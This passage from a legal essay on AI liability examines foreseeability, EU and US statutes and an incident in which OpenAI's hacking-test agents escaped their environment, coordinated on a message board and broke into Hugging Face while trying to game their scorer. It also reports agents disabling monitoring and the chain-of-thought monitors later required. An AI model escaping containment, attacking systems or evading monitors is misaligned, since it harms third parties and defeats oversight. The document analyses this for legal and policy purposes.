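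The arguments are much weaker against precautions that ordinary users would barely notice. Tesla could have limited where drivers used Autopilot without depriving anyone of a car. A developer can require confirmation before an agent moves a large sum of money, or stop a chatbot from discussing suicide methods with a child, and still allow the nurse's question to be answered.

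## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of each standard

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some of the agents left the test environment and attacked real systems. Nobody had misused the agents. OpenAI had trained the models, designed the test environment and run the test, so it was developer, deployer and user at once.

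According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on an internal research model carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public, played a smaller part. OpenAI had left off the safeguards its products use to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

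METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

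The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had not obtained it properly. They were wrong about the scorer, so the attack could not have improved their results. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On all these accounts, the agents were pursuing a good score by unauthorised means, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier.

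### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to date much of what the company's staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew then |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | Not stated |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, and some of the messages |
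| 27 June | A security alert led to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity disabled an internal service | Security staff, who found that someone had taken control of it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs | Security staff, though their leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, until an alert on 19 July and an investigation the next day |

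OpenAI writes in the technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account it published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which is the wording a plaintiff's lawyer would quote.

METR's investigation leaves many of the legally important questions open. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity in the week of the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warn that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flag. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, which a negligence suit would largely be about.

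### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. Besides the remedies in the title, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

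California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models securely while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. In the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

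The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint says the number comes from OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The number means little without dates and descriptions. Only incidents from before the break-in could have warned OpenAI of it, and 80 attacks on other companies would be very different evidence from 80 agents that each opened a forbidden web page. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents.

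Neither of California's claims is for negligence, so the state may win without proving that the attack was foreseeable. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone was injured, and a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. To decide whether OpenAI's assurances were fraudulent, the court would compare them with the company's practice. Foreseeability is more relevant to whether the testing was "unfair", because one test California courts use weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, much as the Hand formula does.

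The nuisance claim could require proof that OpenAI actually knew of the danger, not just that the danger was foreseeable. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint, relying on findings that they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger. That may be why California accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards.

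Court orders to change OpenAI's practices would address future danger, so the attack would help California show that another might happen, even if nobody could have predicted the first one in July. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can respond that its new safeguards have made another attack unlikely.

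OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The objection is fair if California is treating OpenAI more harshly than other companies with the same problem. It would be a poor defence on foreseeability, because a lab can foresee a danger that every major lab has identified. For that defence to work, OpenAI would also have to argue that the labs identified the danger only after July.

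Other states are also relying on consumer law. In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

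### Whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty

Suppose that Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence. It would have difficulty using product liability, which covers products that a company has sold or supplied to others, because the research model had never left OpenAI. Negligence has no such limit, so a chemical company that carelessly causes an explosion in its laboratory is liable for its neighbours' injuries even if it never sold the chemical.

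The judge would first decide whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty. The answer could depend on whose law applied, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver stopped beside a California motorway for a snack, and another driver veered off the road, hit the lorry and died. California's highest court held that judges deciding duty should consider foreseeability in broad terms. The court asked whether stopping beside a motorway is likely enough to lead to a collision, regardless of why the other driver left the road. A New York judge might look more closely at the particular facts.

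A narrow test would suit OpenAI, because the judge would ask whether it could have anticipated that hundreds of agents it meant to isolate would find one another, combine previously unknown flaws and attack Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI describes the episode as "an outlier scenario" arising from a rare combination of events, and as the first known case of agents collectively attacking someone without authorisation. Specialists disagree about how predictable it was. One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted".

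Even under this test, OpenAI would have to explain what happened in May. Agents had already exchanged messages and reached the internet, and some had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the use of those accounts on 26 May was connected to the July attack, but it has not said whether anyone there knew about that use at the time. If someone did, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had seen a small version of the same sequence, involving the same company, about six weeks before the attack.

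Under a category test, a court would ask whether agents that OpenAI had told to hack, running without their usual safeguards, might attack computers outside the test. OpenAI built an isolated environment partly to prevent uncontrolled network activity, so it could hardly deny foreseeing this kind of danger. A judge might still worry about the number of possible victims, since an agent loose on the internet could attack almost anyone. But the agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material related to their tests, which made it a more predictable target than most companies.

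### The bar on purely financial loss

Hugging Face might lose at this stage even if the judge accepted that the attack was foreseeable, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued for income they lost after a leak from a storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes for months. California's highest court rejected their claims, although it was easy to predict that shops would suffer when their customers moved away. The court was concerned that there would be no sensible way to limit liability, because the shops' suppliers and employees had lost money too. New York's highest court ruled similarly in 2001 against businesses that lost trade when a partial building collapse closed the streets around them.

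Hugging Face has a better case than those shops because the agents attacked it directly. But it would still have to show damage to property. If the agents corrupted its data or made servers unusable, some courts would count that as property damage. Copying a code repository leaves the original intact, and paying engineers to investigate is a financial loss rather than property damage. Hugging Face's customers would have weaker claims. A start-up that lost a contract because the site was down for a day would be in much the same position as the Californian shops.

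The federal law against hacking lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it requires intentional or knowing conduct and expressly excludes suits over negligently designed software. OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face may have a claim for breach of contract, depending on the terms of service.

None of the three foreseeability tests removes this obstacle. Abungu's reform would not help either, because it is limited to personal injury. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to prevent financial losses from an agent's misconduct might help if it extended to hacking.

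### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

If the claim reached a jury, the dispute would be about precautions, most obviously monitoring. OpenAI has software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and flags misbehaviour. The company already used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

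Filters that stopped the models from hacking would have spoiled the measurement, so OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which could have alerted staff without changing what the models could do. A jury would probably want to know why OpenAI left monitoring off, and the company has not said. OpenAI already owned the software and used it elsewhere, so it could not easily argue that the burden of running it was too great.

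OpenAI's statement would also help Hugging Face with factual causation. But the statement is about the system in use in August, after OpenAI had learned from the attack, and the July version may have worked less well. An alert also might not have led staff to stop the agents. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated and let the run continue. OpenAI could hardly rely on this to argue that another alert would have made no difference, because the jury would have to assume that staff would have responded reasonably.

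A testing-based standard is hard to apply here because the test caused the harm, so the question is what OpenAI should have checked before running it. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found flaws it had missed. It might have learned more by examining how the model had behaved in training. When it reviewed the training records after the attack, it found that agents had increasingly tried to get round the limits of their environments during one of the training runs behind the model, and had sometimes been rewarded for doing so. This makes the harm partly programmed, though OpenAI never meant to reward such behaviour.

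Hugging Face would argue that a careful company would have looked at those records before giving the model a hacking test. OpenAI would answer that it had improved its search using what it learned from the attack, so the same review in June might have found much less. Outsiders cannot yet tell which company is right. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require researchers to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. A lawsuit could give Hugging Face's experts some of this access.

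OpenAI's staff had seen some of the warning signs themselves, so Hugging Face would not have to rely only on what better checks would have revealed. Its leaders' ignorance would be a weak defence for OpenAI, since courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the run in June or waited longer before resuming in July. OpenAI could reply that its staff investigated each alert, repaired the faults they found and did not know at the time everything that its report now describes.

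Jurors might not readily accept that answer. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may take an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Hindsight bias would contribute to this. The table above, for example, makes the danger look more obvious than it was to an engineer who saw only one of the alerts.

### Whether the attack was too unusual

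On proximate cause, OpenAI would again emphasise the unusual sequence of events, including the message board and the agents' mistaken theory about the scorer, much as the Post Office emphasised the exploding lamp in *Hughes*. But if OpenAI was careless, it was because its agents might escape and attack someone's computers, and they did. A jury that used a category test would probably find the connection close enough, while one that required OpenAI to have foreseen the particular sequence might not.

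OpenAI could also blame others, because the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and in a program another company supplied to OpenAI, and used credentials that people had left exposed online. But a company that tests whether agents can find flaws in software should expect them to find some. Hugging Face's share of the blame would depend on whether it had been careless about its own security, and a flaw that nobody had discovered doesn't prove that it was.

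The category test therefore helps Hugging Face most in establishing duty, in a state whose judges examine the facts closely, and in establishing proximate cause. It matters less for breach, where the jury would be considering particular warnings and precautions. The testing-based standard matters mainly if OpenAI can show that its staff did not understand the warnings they received. If the judge treats Hugging Face's loss as purely financial, the claim will probably fail under any of the standards.

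### Whether other developers now have notice

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and predicted that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities. After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and particularly after it published its technical report on 26 August, a developer of comparable models could not plausibly say it had never heard of agents escaping from a test and attacking another company. Two days after the July disclosure, members of Congress introduced a bill that named the incident, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

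Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Such an incident puts the company concerned on notice from the day it discovers the incident, but puts competitors on notice only once they could have found out. If Anthropic had kept a June hack private, for example, that hack would not show what OpenAI should have known in July. Courts therefore have a reason to look at when incidents were disclosed as well as when they happened.

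Notice also extends to precautions. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rival that runs similar tests without comparable safeguards would have to explain why. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that by September labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. A developer that knows its isolation may fail has more reason to monitor its agents.

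The warning is more relevant to some agents than others. The models in the July attack were unusually persistent and skilled at hacking, and they worked in very long runs with reduced safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The break-in is therefore strong evidence of what a developer should expect when it tests a powerful model's hacking ability, but much weaker evidence of what to expect from an agent that books restaurants.

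## How statutes and bills define what is foreseeable

Lawmakers can settle part of the foreseeability question before any case reaches court. California has barred one argument about AI autonomy, and the European Union has made liability for software depend on whether it was defective, regardless of what its maker foresaw. Several American proposals would go further than California.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

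California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The text in Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it applies to both the developer of a scheduling agent and a hospital that uses it. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

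Subsection (c) limits the ban by preserving every other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and by letting a defendant show that somebody else was at fault. Karnow proposed in 1996 that an agent's independence be treated as a superseding cause in itself. A developer can no longer argue this, but it can still argue that no careful developer would have anticipated what the agent did.

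Business groups strongly influenced this provision. The version that legislators considered in spring 2025 had no subsection (c). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records a complaint from the trade group TechNet that the bill "eliminates key arguments regarding foreseeability". The committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then warned senators that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in reply. The Senate later added that reassurance to the bill.

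The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) could cause confusion because it analyses the amended bill but still describes it as an attempt to rule out the argument that an AI system "acted unforeseeably". That sentence comes from an analysis of the earlier version, and a judge would probably follow the enacted text.

The same document gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without adequately testing it at construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. It can argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override. It can also argue to a jury that an unmarked closure was too unusual to test for, though this would be difficult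 because road closures are common.

AB 316 probably won't change many results. The Senate committee found no case in which a defendant had used the autonomy defence successfully, and Air Canada had already lost with a version of it in Canada. A lawyer may also try to revive the defence by claiming that the agent was so independent that nobody could have foreseen its conduct, which subsection (c) seems to allow. This claim would require evidence of what the developer knew and what testing could have shown, whereas the old defence required only that the agent had acted alone.

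### Foreseeable use in the EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) It treats software as a product, a point on which American courts still disagree. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

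A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". To decide this, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", its ability to keep learning after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it.

Foreseeability therefore applies mainly to how people will use the product, and much less to how it will fail. The developer of the home agent can foresee that customers will connect a stove and go to sleep. If they are entitled to expect that the agent won't heat the stove at night, the agent is defective even though nobody predicted the faulty inference. Emergent behaviour is fairly easy to deal with under this rule, although it is much harder to deal with in negligence.

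It is harder to say how much safety people are entitled to expect from a general-purpose agent. A developer could argue that everybody knows such agents make mistakes. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation. No court has yet done so under the new rules.

The EU AI Act mentions misuse, but the directive's test for a defect doesn't. A driver who looks away from the road is probably still using the car in a foreseeable way, but it would be hard to argue that someone who uses a chatbot to plan a murder is doing so.

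Under the directive, misuse by a third party does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own third of the victims' compensation, not counting punitive damages. Under this rule, the maker of a defective car would owe all of it and would have to try to recover a share from the driver. The rule would also apply if a stranger planted text that hijacked a badly protected agent. A court may reduce the award only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible.

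### Defects that nobody could have discovered

One of the manufacturer's defences, the development risk defence, also involves foreseeability. A company escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The directive's test is considerably stricter than constructive knowledge in negligence, where a developer only has to show that reasonable testing would have missed the fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs and each test run costs $200, finding it would probably take 30,000 runs and $6 million, which is more than the Hand formula requires. But the fault is discoverable, so the cost of finding it should not help the developer under the directive.

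Older cases on a similar defence support this reading. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew of the risk but could not test individual bags of blood. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. A court that took the same view of AI might hold that developers know agents misbehave unpredictably, so they cannot use the defence merely because a particular fault was impossible to find. The defence would then rarely apply to agents, and developers would certainly contest that interpretation.

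The defence also seems to take later knowledge into account if the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers would then have to follow new research after release. While it has control, it also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

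The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that releases open model weights to promote its business may not qualify. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and the original manufacturer did not foresee the change in its risk assessment. People who strip out a model's safeguards may therefore be harder to treat as manufacturers if the developer recorded that risk than if it overlooked it.

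### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It may also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant faced with millions of lines of an agent's logs.

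If a company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the plaintiff suffered, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once a plaintiff has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes. Judges can also presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the plaintiff has shown that the defect, the link or both are likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

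The rule on malfunctions resembles the stronger version of the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts, since both shift the burden of proof to the company. It would help the resident whose stove came on at night, because the resident would not have to reconstruct a missing test programme. The disclosure rule is less effective against a company that never tested, because it covers only evidence the company has. But ignorance protects a company less under the directive than in negligence, because the plaintiff does not have to prove what the company knew.

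### Losses and companies the directive covers

Under the directive, individuals but not companies can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Damage to property used only for professional purposes is excluded, as is damage to data used professionally. PocketOS, SaaStr and Hugging Face could not claim. William Baude probably could not claim for his lecture notes either, because they were for work, but someone who lost family photographs to the same error could.

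According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The developer has a defence if it can show that the defect came from the design of the finished product. In the imagined clinic case, Anthropic might argue that the defect lay in how Cursor let its agent act on newly found credentials.

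Under the directive, a company is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, so the directive would be unlikely to cover a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over reviving the proposal. One supporter, the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak, wants a new act that would cover testing and development.

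### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

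Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had not become a government bill by 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline.

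The delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, its judges will have to interpret the old one in line with the directive, as far as the old law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ on the development risk defence, because the directive lets states depart from it. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping the defence, with an exception for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it. If nobody could have discovered a fault in an agent, its developer could escape liability to a German victim but not to a Finnish one. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for the presumption in technically complex cases, and that wording may conflict with the directive.

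### Safety reports as evidence of what a developer knew

Some American laws contain few rules on compensation but will produce evidence for people seeking damages. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain disasters involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The listed causes include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

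A developer that has published a plan for preventing such an event can hardly argue that the event was unforeseeable. The plan may also help to prove breach if, for example, the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. A company's own rules are good evidence of which precautions it thought practical, though they don't determine what reasonable care requires.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. These deadlines should make it easier to establish who knew what and when. The dates of OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in are public largely because the company chose to release them.

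However, a confidential report shows only what the reporting company knew. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so competitors may never see them, and plaintiffs would have to obtain them through the court. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027 and leave out names, could put the whole industry on notice of a type of incident if they are detailed enough.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer would find it hard to dismiss an auditor's warning, and a clean audit would support its claim to have taken care. Mandatory audits also make it harder for companies to avoid looking for faults, and Ramakrishnan favoured legal duties to investigate for the same reason.

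These laws will be much less useful after everyday accidents. A framework about catastrophes does not have to mention stoves, and a single kitchen fire is far below California's threshold. Even some serious events may not require a report, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, though it might have qualified on other grounds.

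### Proposals before Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. It has not become law. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Plaintiffs would no longer have to persuade a judge that software is a product, which was a central issue in *Garcia*. But foreseeable risks would still matter in these familiar kinds of claim, so the act would do more to help an emergent-behaviour case reach court than to determine its outcome.

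The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would depart further from the ordinary test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes it as making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule would avoid much of the argument about what was foreseeable. OpenAI might be liable for its agents' attack on Hugging Face simply because it didn't intend the attack, even if the attack had been impossible to predict.

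The proposal appears less helpful to a customer such as Lemkin, who was not a third party, or to the victim of a crime that the user intended. A lot would depend on whose intention counts, because a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank intends the break-in but the developer does not.

Senators from both parties have also argued for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They think this liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

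### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, deals with foreseeability more directly than the other American texts. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It would also make a harmful output the product of the model "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person". A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

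This would resolve much of the dispute over how to describe the harm. A developer could no longer argue that nobody had foreseen the particular inference that lit the stove. Foreseeability would still matter, though, because courts would use existing product liability law to decide whether the model was defective. They would consider whether the developer had guarded against "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and emergent capabilities, and whether its red-teamers had enough time, skill and independence to find foreseeable failures. In many states a design claim also requires a foreseeable *risk*. A developer might therefore concede that the output is irrelevant but argue that the whole category of danger was unknown, which is roughly the position under *Hughes*.

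Some of the bill's details address weaknesses in current law. A developer could not rely on a safeguard that was impractical to use, which would matter in a case like PocketOS's, where the advertised guardrails did not work. The developer would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against it. Companies would therefore gain less from keeping no records, though they would still have reason to word their records cautiously.

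The bill would also settle most of the argument about open-weight models in favour of plaintiffs. A developer would cease to be the manufacturer if it proved that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine retraining would not count, nor would any modification the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Removing the safeguards would fall under that exclusion, so the defence in *Robinson* would rarely help developers.

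That could be too strict in some cases. A developer might release a model that added almost nothing to what criminals could already do, and then remain the manufacturer of every foreseeable variant. The developer could defend itself because the plaintiff would still have to prove a defect and causation, but this might take a long case.

The bill would cover only models that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption without meaningful human control. It would exclude a program that only controls a stove, but might cover a general-purpose model running the same stove.

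### Common-law views from Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore have so far relied on official guidance and discussion instead of a general statute on AI liability. In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on AI agents. In July the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of leading practitioners and academics, published a non-binding statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The Solicitors Journal reports that both documents found that contract and negligence law can handle many cases with some adaptation. Both also recognised that foreseeability, breach and causation may be hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct how an agent reached its decision.

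The taskforce saw little prospect of applying vicarious liability directly to an AI system, because an AI system is not a legal person. An employer may still be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work. The taskforce's view is a further reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison between AI agents and employees who go on a frolic.

Older software precedents may be of limited help in cases about trained agents. In the Singaporean case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a system failure. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. That works for software that follows fixed rules, but a trained agent may take a step that no programmer ever considered. A court would then have to look at what the company knew when it trained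 and released the model.

The Singapore paper also discusses strict liability by analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, the nineteenth-century English case about dangerous things that escape from someone's land. The analogy suits an agent that escapes from a test environment, but English law would still require foreseeability, because the House of Lords held in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) that even under *Rylands* the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage. Other commentators compare agents to animals. The keeper of a tame animal is usually liable only if careless or aware that it was dangerous, so an earlier test result would show awareness of the danger, much as a dog's first bite does.

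In Britain, insurers promptly pay the victims of self-driving car accidents and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). The paper proposes a similar principle for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy and more responsibility for developers at the higher levels. Under that principle, the argument that an agent acted by itself would count against its developer, because the user had less control.

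The table compares the texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Who is liable | Role of foreseeability | Effect on emergent behaviour and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Remains available as a defence | Bars the autonomy defence; leaves misuse arguments open |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026; many states late | Manufacturers, component makers, importers and some sellers | Applies to use and connected products; undiscoverable defects may be excused | Covers unpredicted faults; third-party misuse does not reduce liability for a defect |
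| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (California, New York, Illinois) | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 | Do not decide who compensates victims | Frameworks, incident reports and audits can show what a developer knew | Most useful for large-scale dangers |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Bill | Mainly developers | Remains important to design and warning claims | Treats AI as a product, but leaves much of the argument to courts |
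| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Developers | Could be largely replaced by whether the action was unintended | Favours third parties harmed by emergent behaviour; effect on deliberate misuse unclear |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal for state legislatures | Developers, distributors and deployers | Irrelevant to the specific output, relevant to whether the model was defective | Bars the defence of unexpected behaviour; expects safeguards against foreseeable misuse |
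| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement | Non-binding | People and companies, under existing law | Remains part of negligence | Proof may be difficult when an agent is unpredictable |
| Singapore discussion paper | No firm conclusions | People and companies, under existing law | Remains part of negligence; strict liability is one option | Leaves the choice of standard open |

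## Wider foreseeability compared with strict liability and with the present law

Widening foreseeability would make it easier to show that a developer should have taken care. A developer that did take care would still owe nothing, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm regardless. Economists compare these rules by how much care each leads a company to take and how much of the risky activity the company then carries on.

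### Care and the amount of activity

Suppose a home agent with access to a stove causes an average of $10 of harm per household each year. A confirmation step costs $3 per household and reduces the harm to $4. Any further precaution would cost more than it saved, so the Hand formula requires only the confirmation step.

Under negligence, a developer that omits the step must pay for the accidents the step would have prevented, which average $6, so it spends the $3. It has then taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the remaining $4. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so it owes $10 without the step and $4 with it. It again adds the step, at a total cost of $7.

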